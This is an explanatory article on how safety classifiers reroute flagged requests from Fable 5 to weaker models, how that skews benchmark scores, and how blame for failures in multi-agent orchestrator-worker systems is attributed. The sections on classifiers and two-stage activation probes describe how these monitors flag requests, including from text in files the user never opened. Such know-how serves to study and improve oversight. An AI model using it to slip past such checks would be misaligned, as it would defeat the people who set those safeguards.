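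Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored almost the same on most coding tests in the Anthropic system card. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 finishing 20.9% of trials | 84.3% |
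| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If both versions did equally well on the unflagged trials, the entire 3.7-point gap comes from the 20.9% of trials that were flagged. The loss on those trials is then 3.7/0.209, or nearly 18 points. This is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole test. Replacing Mythos with Opus on a random fifth of trials should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points.

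The extra loss has two likely causes. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks on which Opus is weakest, or Opus may have done worse because it took over mid-task and had to continue another model's half-finished work, much as a robot's second skill has to start wherever the first one left the arm. Running Opus from the start on the flagged tasks would help separate the two. If it did much better that way, the handoff would be the cause. Chance may also have contributed, since 3.7 points is only about 16 trials in 445.

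### The stricter classifier of July

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of US export controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Some of these false positives are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

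The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing company showed that the model's weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Until then, paddo writes, users who noticed the change had insisted that the model had become dumber.

The training-data company Mercor tested the July release on APEX-SWE, its benchmark with two kinds of software task. "Integration" tasks involve building connections between systems, and "observability" tasks involve debugging from the data that running software produces. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these scores:

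| APEX-SWE | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| Average of the two | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |

The equally weighted averages in the last row match Mercor's overall score of 54.8% and the drop of roughly ten points that it describes. Fable 5 still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%.

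Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. But it also writes that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which describes a loss of ability. Mercor did not publish how many tasks were rerouted or a separate score for them, so we can only work out what each explanation would require.

If blocked tasks counted as failures, the classifier could explain the whole drop, without any change in the model, by blocking about 28% (19.3/69.67) of the observability tasks that Fable 5 could previously attempt. If Opus 4.8's answers counted instead, and Opus solved 45.3% of those tasks, the classifier would have to reroute about 79% of them (19.3/(69.67 − 45.3)). Both estimates assume that the classifier picked tasks of typical difficulty. A count of rerouted tasks would show which estimate is closer.

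Mercor's other benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers professional work such as finance and law. The score there barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%, which is consistent with a classifier aimed at cybersecurity. Mercor also reports that Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 in July. These counts show almost no change either, but they work out to 51.3% and 50.6%, which don't match the reported scores. The scores and the counts probably measure different things, but Mercor does not explain the difference.

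### Telling a routing change from a loss of ability

Evaluators had struggled with fallback from the start. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also in The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. They then differed in how they handled those answers.

| Test | Share rerouted | Scoring of rerouted tasks | Fable 5's result |
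|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | Opus 4.8's answers counted | 64.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 38%, by subtraction | Two scores published | 93.18% with Opus's answers, 55.56% with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Scored separately and combined | 22.8% alone, 17.6% when rerouted, 22.0% combined |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus's answers counted and 94th when refusals counted as failures. The higher score estimates how often a user of the app gets a correct answer, and the lower one estimates how often a developer without fallback does. Neither measures Fable 5's own ability to answer science questions. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so handing over more than a third of the questions seems to have lowered the higher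 score by about a point.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were rerouted, the combined rate should be 21.0% (0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6). The reported rate is 22.0%, which would mean that only about 15% were rerouted. The benchmark may weight its tasks unequally, or the 35% may include tasks that one of the two scores leaves out. Publishing the number of tasks in each group would clear this up.

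A small example shows why evaluators need both a record of the answering model and separate scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks.

| Situation | Tasks Fable answers | Fable solves | Tasks Opus answers | Opus solves | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 63 (70%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 67 |
| Stricter classifier | 60 | 42 (70%) | 40 | 16 (40%) | 58 |
| Weaker model | 90 | 54 (60%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 58 |

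The total falls from 67 to 58 whether the classifier becomes stricter or the model becomes weaker. With a stricter classifier, Fable receives fewer tasks, but its success rate stays at 70%. If the model has become weaker, it receives the same tasks and solves fewer. The total alone doesn't show which happened, just as a steady success rate may not reveal that an agent never opened some of its skills.

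Separate scores can still mislead if the classifier changes which tasks Fable answers. If it removes the hardest debugging problems, Fable's success rate will rise even if the model has become slightly worse. The safest comparison uses only the tasks that Fable answered in both rounds, which in the example are the 60 left after the classifier became stricter.

In long tasks, the switch can happen partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes did the first part of a task and Opus 4.8 did the rest. If the log names only the final model, evaluators would blame Opus alone for a failure that Fable, or a bad handoff between the two, might have caused. Evaluators also need a record of the step at which the switch occurred, and ideally a second run in which Opus does the whole task.

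These records would also have helped in August 2025. If ChatGPT had labeled each answer with the model's name, users could have compared the reasoning model's answers on launch day with its answers the next day. Similar quality would have suggested that the router was at fault.

### When a false positive is worth its cost

A handover that gives a harmless request a worse answer looks like an arbitration error if we consider only the user's task, since Fable 5 was available and would have done better. But the classifier is also meant to protect people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a cyberattack.

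Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, judging from what the classifier can observe. Let H be the extra harm that Fable 5's answer would allow compared with the fallback model's, and c the loss to a legitimate user who gets the weaker answer. Handing over the request is the better choice if

p × H > (1 − p) × c

If H is 10,000 times as large as c, this holds whenever p is more than about one in 10,000. Near that threshold, even a perfectly adjusted arbiter would hand over thousands of harmless requests for each harmful one. A handover can be right even when the suspicion behind it is probably wrong, as with the Cruise car's choice after a collision.

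Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument for biology. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and harmful research may closely resemble medical research. Developing a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

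This is a good reason to accept many false positives, but not all of them. H is small whenever the fallback model could give the same help, because handing over the request then prevents little. And c can be large. A missed optimization in a hobby project matters very little, but a researcher who works mainly on virology loses most of what they paid for. A debugging task that fails after an hour because a classifier changed the model halfway through may also have a higher c than one that Opus 4.8 handled from the start.

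Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic set the threshold well without knowing what share of flagged requests were really harmful and how many harmful requests the classifiers missed. Benchmarks don't provide either figure, because nearly all their tasks are harmless. A coding benchmark can precisely measure how much the safeguard reduces performance on harmless tasks, but not how much harm it prevents.

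### Fewer handovers since August 2026

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for which requests to flag, consulted experts about them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly stay with Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

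The size of this reduction suggests that a better classifier would have avoided most of the earlier biology handovers. The arbiter could not yet distinguish between these requests, so the handovers were not necessarily mistakes on its part at the time.

Opus 5 also has a fallback, and its arbiter works in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request. If the probe flags something, a second model trained for this purpose evaluates the input and output. Exchanges classified as a cybersecurity risk go to Opus 4.8, which happens less often than with Fable 5.

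Two stages can reduce false positives without running a compute-intensive check on every request. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the probe flags 99 of these and 5,000 harmless ones. If the second model then clears 90% of the harmless requests and mistakenly clears five harmful ones, the system hands over 94 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Compared with using the probe alone, this avoids 4,500 false positives but misses five more harmful requests, and the second model examines only about 5% of the traffic. Whether this is an improvement again depends on H and c.

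The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, memory and connected tools, and any of these can trigger a switch to another model. A sentence in a document the user has never opened may therefore move them off the model they selected. To explain the switch, an engineer needs a record of which text triggered it and which model answered.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with adjusted safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, wrote that it "does security work now". It solved 58 of 63 runs, compared with 57 for Fable 5, so the change in what the product would do for users barely affected the score.

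The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share their weights, and notes that Anthropic attributed it to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on unrelated tasks. The gap in June had been 3.7 points. It could have widened even if the classifiers had not become less precise, because a stronger main model also loses more whenever a weaker one replaces it.

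In the next version, Fable 5.2, many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models when the safeguards flag them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for verification and receive adjusted safeguards. Verification gives the arbiter information that isn't in the request. A vetted laboratory and an anonymous account may ask the same question about how a toxin binds to a cell, but the chance that the request is harmful differs, and so does the best choice of model.

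## Teams of language-model agents: dividing blame between orchestrator and workers

A team of language-model agents can switch dozens of times during a single task, whereas a chat product that hands a request to a second model usually switches only once. When a team's run fails, any choice or piece of work along the way may have caused the failure. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution".

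*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An orchestrator reads the user's request, breaks it into parts and picks a worker for the next part. Each worker is typically a language model with its own tools, such as a web browser or a file reader. The worker's output goes into a shared record, which the orchestrator reads before it picks again. This continues until the orchestrator declares the task finished or the run reaches a step limit. In Magentic-One, a Microsoft system that several studies use, the orchestrator directs a web browser agent called WebSurfer, a file reader, a programmer and a command line.

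The orchestrator is the arbiter and the workers are the skills. But the orchestrator also writes each worker's instructions, so a worker may fail because the orchestrator assigned it the wrong job or described the right job badly.

### Scoring the plan and the execution separately

Robotics researchers had a simple way to separate the two kinds of error before such teams became common. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a program that chose among a kitchen robot's skills. For each skill, it multiplied a language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot then ran the skill with the highest product.

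Suppose someone asks for help with a spill, and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and "find a sponge" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, where the second factor is the skill's estimated chance of success. The robot therefore looks for a sponge first. The success estimate works like a soft initiation set. Removing the estimate lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 67%.

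The researchers gave the robot 101 instructions and scored each one twice. For the first score, three people judged whether the chosen skills could fulfill the instruction, even if the robot failed to carry them out. For the second, three people watched the robot and judged whether it had done what the instruction asked. Two of the three had to agree.

| Kitchen | Correct plan | Task completed | Lost in planning | Lost in execution |
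|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot learned its skills | 84% | 74% | 16 points | 10 points |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% | 19 points | 21 points |

The last two columns assume that no task succeeded with a bad plan. On that assumption, planning caused about 62% of the failures in the mock kitchen and 48% in the real one, although the planner had hardly changed. Its share fell because the skills worked less well in the real kitchen. For one group of plainly worded instructions, 93% of the plans were correct in both kitchens, but the completion rate dropped from 87% in the mock kitchen to 47% in the real one. An arbiter's share of the blame therefore depends on the skills it works with.

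The researchers attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

Zhu and colleagues similarly use two scores to evaluate teams of language models. One is how often the orchestrator's individual steps were right, and the other is how often the team finished the task. They ran 679 tasks with the same seven workers and changed only the orchestrator model. Some of the results are below, all for models from 2025.

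| Orchestrator | Steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 11.7% |

The two scores rank the models differently. Claude made the most correct steps, but Gemini's team finished 50% more tasks. One wrong step can ruin a task, so the number of tasks finished also depends on whether the errors cluster in a few tasks or spread across many.

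The range in the last column is good evidence of arbitration error. With the same workers available, Gemini's team finished 36.7 percentage points more tasks than DeepSeek-R1's, so at least that much of DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was avoidable without improving any worker. Some of that gap may have come from poorly written instructions rather than poor choices of worker.

### Who causes more failures?

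Zhu and colleagues also examined failed runs and labeled the agent at fault in each. They built four teams, one each for writing research reports, programming, browsing the web and answering questions from a document collection. GPT-4o was the orchestrator in all four, and the workers were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The labelers attributed each failure either to the orchestrator, for planning and routing errors, or to a worker, for errors in using tools.

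On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of the failures and the workers caused 32.3%. The orchestrator's share was highest in the document team (79.0%), where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers, and lowest in the web team (63.8%). If the average gives each team equal weight, the orchestrator's share in each of the other two teams must have been close to 64%, so the document team raised the average noticeably.

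According to the same study, a failure counted against the orchestrator in these shares may have begun with a worker. An orchestrator can often recover from a worker's failure by noticing the problem and rearranging the remaining work, but each recovery adds to the record and makes the next decision harder. If the orchestrator later loses track and repeats itself or stops too soon, the failure is labeled "orchestrator".

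Another experiment in the study supports this. The researchers measured how undecided the orchestrator was between workers (the entropy of its choice) and fitted a curve to how this changed during a run. When they replaced the workers' outputs with correct ones, the curve's initial swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the indecision therefore came from the workers' original outputs. Because the experiment measured indecision rather than failure, a more direct test would count how many failed runs succeed once the workers' outputs are correct.

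Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Agents that act on the outside world, by browsing websites or editing code, caused about half or more of the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%.

| | *Recognize Your Orchestrator* | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
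| Systems | Four teams, each with a central orchestrator | Magentic-One, a system that builds a new team for each task, and a single-agent programming system |
| Possible culprits | Orchestrator or worker | Every component, grouped by role |
| Basis for blame | Type of error | Earliest step at which failure was inevitable |
| Orchestrator's share | 67.7% | 18–29% |

The choice of systems explains some of the gap. A single-agent programming system has no team to manage, and Chen and colleagues treat its planning and tool use as separate components. But the choice of systems cannot explain all of the gap, because both studies include a team modeled on Magentic-One and draw tasks from two of the same test sets.

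The rules for assigning blame probably matter more. Suppose an orchestrator picks a poor worker that could still have succeeded. This is a routing error under Zhu and colleagues' categories, but under Chen and colleagues' rule, failure was not yet inevitable, so the blame moves to whatever happened later, often in a worker. Their rule can also move blame from a worker to the orchestrator, if the orchestrator misses a worker's mistake that it was explicitly responsible for catching.

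The TraceElephant results also suggest that the orchestrator may matter more than its share of the blame indicates. In Magentic-One and the programming system, the decisive steps were concentrated early in the run, which Chen and colleagues link to initial planning and routing. Labeling one set of runs under both rules would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Until someone does that, the comparison of different orchestrators with the same workers is better evidence than either set of shares.

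### The decisive error

Most research on failure attribution uses a definition from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs published in 2025. A step is a decisive error if replacing its wrong action with a right one would have made the run succeed. When several steps qualify, the benchmark asks for the earliest. In the notation of Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the decisive step is

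i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

where τ̃ᵢ is the run that would have followed from correcting step i, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose a user attaches a museum's annual report and asks how many people visited in 2023.

1. The orchestrator plans to look up the 2023 attendance figure.
2. It gives the job to a web searcher, although a file reader could have opened the attached report.
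3. The web searcher finds a news article with a table of attendance by year.
4. It copies the figure for 2022.
5. The orchestrator passes this figure on to the user.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run. With step 2 corrected, the file reader would have found the right number. Step 2 came first, so the verdict is that the orchestrator caused the failure.

Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the blame instead falls on the web searcher. The run was still recoverable after step 2, because the article contained the correct figure, and failure became inevitable only at step 4. But if the orchestrator's job included checking the year before answering, the run was recoverable until step 5, and the blame returns to the orchestrator.

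In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes finding the latest step at which a new decision could still make the run succeed. His program keeps everything before a given step and reruns the same model from there many times. To apply the method to the museum example, suppose the orchestrator picks the web searcher 30% of the time, the web searcher copies the wrong row 30% of the time, and the file reader is always right. Nobody checks the answer at step 5.

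| Rerun starts from | Chance of failing again |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9% |
| Step 2 | 9% |
| Step 3 | 30% |
| Step 4 | 30% |
| Step 5 | 100% |

Rerunning from step 1 helps as much as rerunning from step 2, even though the plan was sound, because it also gives the orchestrator another chance to pick the right worker. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show which step caused the failure. Shah's rule is to choose the last step from which rerunning still helps. Here that is step 4, so the web searcher gets the blame.

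Shah also divides the blame using the Shapley value from game theory. A completely new run fails 9% of the time. Keeping the orchestrator's bad choice in place raises this to 30%, and keeping the copying mistake in place too raises it to 100%, so the bad choice adds 21 points and the copying mistake adds 70. In the opposite order, the copying mistake adds 21 and the bad choice adds 70, assuming that the copying mistake does no harm when the file reader has the job. Averaging the two orders gives each 45.5 points. In an artificial test with this structure, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

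| Rule | Step | Culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction rescues the run | 2 | Orchestrator |
| Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | 4 | Web searcher |
| The same rule, if the orchestrator has to check the answer | 5 | Orchestrator |
| Latest step at which a new decision can rescue the run | 4 | Web searcher |
| Shapley value | 2 and 4 | Half each |

The substitution test agrees with the first row. The file reader's chance of success was 1 and the web searcher's was 0.7, so the arbiter's shortfall is 0.3 and the skills' is zero.

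These verdicts are all valid because they suit different repairs. Someone who can edit only the orchestrator's instructions needs to know about step 2, while the maintainer of a web searcher used by many teams needs to know about step 4, because the same mistake will recur in tasks where no file reader can help.

In real runs, the orchestrator and a worker can both be at fault. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. A label that names only one of the two agents omits the other's error.

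### How well automated judges find the culprit

Reading long logs takes people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models as judges instead. A judge usually receives the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table shows the judges' accuracy in several settings. The Who&When rows cover 58 runs of Magentic-One and 126 runs of automatically assembled teams.

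| Failed runs | Method | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatic teams | Model reads the whole log | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Who&When, automatic teams | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Judge sees only outputs | 54% | 17% |
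| TraceElephant | Judge sees full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The 2025 judges were nearly useless for finding the step at fault. Picking a step at random is right 4.2% of the time for the Magentic-One runs and 19.1% of the time for the automatic teams, whose logs are shorter. On the automatic teams, judges that simply read the log did worse than guessing.

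Liao and colleagues (October 2026) got better results by tracing how errors spread. Their program starts from the wrong final answer and works backward through the steps whose information contributed to it. It then separates the step that introduced an error from carriers, which only passed it on, and symptoms, where it became visible. In the museum example, step 5 is both a carrier and a symptom. The program also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action, much like a robot's chattering. It selects up to four candidates, and a model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

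The lead over the previous best method is small. On the Magentic-One runs, it is two more correct answers out of 58 (32.8% against 29.3%). The method also includes rules for deciding whom to blame, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the worker that carried it out. Such rules can make the method's verdicts agree more often with the benchmark's human labels without making either more accurate.

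The results for TraceElephant come from different runs and use a different definition of the decisive step, so they are not directly comparable. They also assume that the judge knows the correct answer. When the judge had full traces but not the answer, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the decisive step.

In the Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues found that judges identified the faulty step 52% of the time when it came late in the run, but only 8% of the time when it came early. Planning mistakes tend to come early and become visible much later, so these judges were weakest where an orchestrator is most likely to go wrong.

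### When people disagree about the answer

Some of the low scores reflect doubtful labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the team to begin with a web search, while another thinks it reasonable to begin by writing code, so they would place the first mistake at different steps.

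Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, the orchestrator and a worker shared the fault, and in seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. Ma and colleagues' figures partly support this. GPT-5 matched the label in 7% of the uncertain runs and 53% of the others, and GPT-4o matched it in 24% and 44%. But the judges were wrong about half the time even where the label seemed sound, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of their errors.

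Another solution is to create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* produces training data from both inserted errors and replays, and a small model trained on it beat much larger general models on Who&When. The labels for inserted errors are certain, but these errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. For example, when an orchestrator picks a slightly worse worker, the log shows no obvious mistake.

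### What full traces add

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but omit some of what it read. A full trace also contains each agent's instructions, the parts of the history it could see, its available tools, and the raw results those tools returned. In TraceElephant, adding this information raised the judges' accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 17% to about 30%, and in identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%.

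In the museum example, suppose the log records only that the web searcher returned the figure for 2022. If the searcher was told to find the 2023 figure, it made a mistake. If the software that assembles its prompt had cut off the year, the searcher may have answered sensibly, and the fault lies with that software rather than with the searcher or the orchestrator's choice. The output is the same in both cases, so the log can't show which one happened. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably assign blame from outputs alone.

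Even with a complete trace, most judges have to estimate what a correction would have changed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step by the effect of correcting it, but the judge only estimates that effect from the log. Liao and colleagues do the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader of a finished log cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They argue that anyone who blames an earlier step should change that step and rerun the agent, or use a method whose accuracy has been checked by such reruns.

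### Why correcting one step gives a noisy answer

Ma and colleagues' program, DoVer, uses a model to guess which step was faulty, then tests the guess by correcting that step. It restores the saved state of the run at that point, rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its message to a worker, and runs the team three times from there. The guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but made little progress.

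Across three sets of tasks, between 29% and 67% of tests were inconclusive, often because a worker could not follow the corrected instruction. In one case, the program told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of a page, but WebSurfer could only scroll one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues then gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. After that, correcting the orchestrator's messages solved three previously inconclusive runs. A weak skill can thus make it impossible to tell whether the arbiter was at fault.

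The results are also noisy because the agents behave differently each time. Suppose a correction really does raise the chance of success to 60%. The probability that at least two of three runs succeed is then

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

so the test would fail to confirm a useful correction about a third of the time. A useless correction to a run that succeeds 20% of the time anyway would pass about 10% of the time. To guard against this, researchers can also rerun the step without changing anything, as Shah does, and compare the two success rates.

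That comparison can require many runs. A researcher needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one. A Magentic-One run in TraceElephant contains 29 model calls on average, and any of them might need testing. Rerunning some tasks, such as sending email or moving money, is also impossible or unsafe unless the researcher replaces the real tools with simulated ones.

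Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by checking only the three steps after a correction. They found that many runs still fail after a sound correction, and that longer reruns pick up unrelated variation. The short window makes the test more stable, but it shows only whether the next few steps improve, not whether the whole run would have succeeded. Replay raised their judges' accuracy at identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 runs.

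A rerun may not start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and continued from each one using fixed rules instead of a language model. The simulator made tools fail at random, but the saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Saving the position in the random number sequence fixed it.

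These differences never changed the final outcome in that experiment, but a language model's variation between runs may well be larger. Shah notes that models on shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. He found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly, but the large commercial models usually used as orchestrators seldom run that way.

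Testing the orchestrator's choice takes less compute than testing the whole run. A researcher can give the orchestrator the recorded history at step 2 a hundred times and count how often it picks the file reader, much as a model in the routing-only test names skills without using them. Judging whether the choice was a mistake also requires knowing how well the alternatives would have done, as in Liu and Jing's audit of options, and here that means letting the other workers try.
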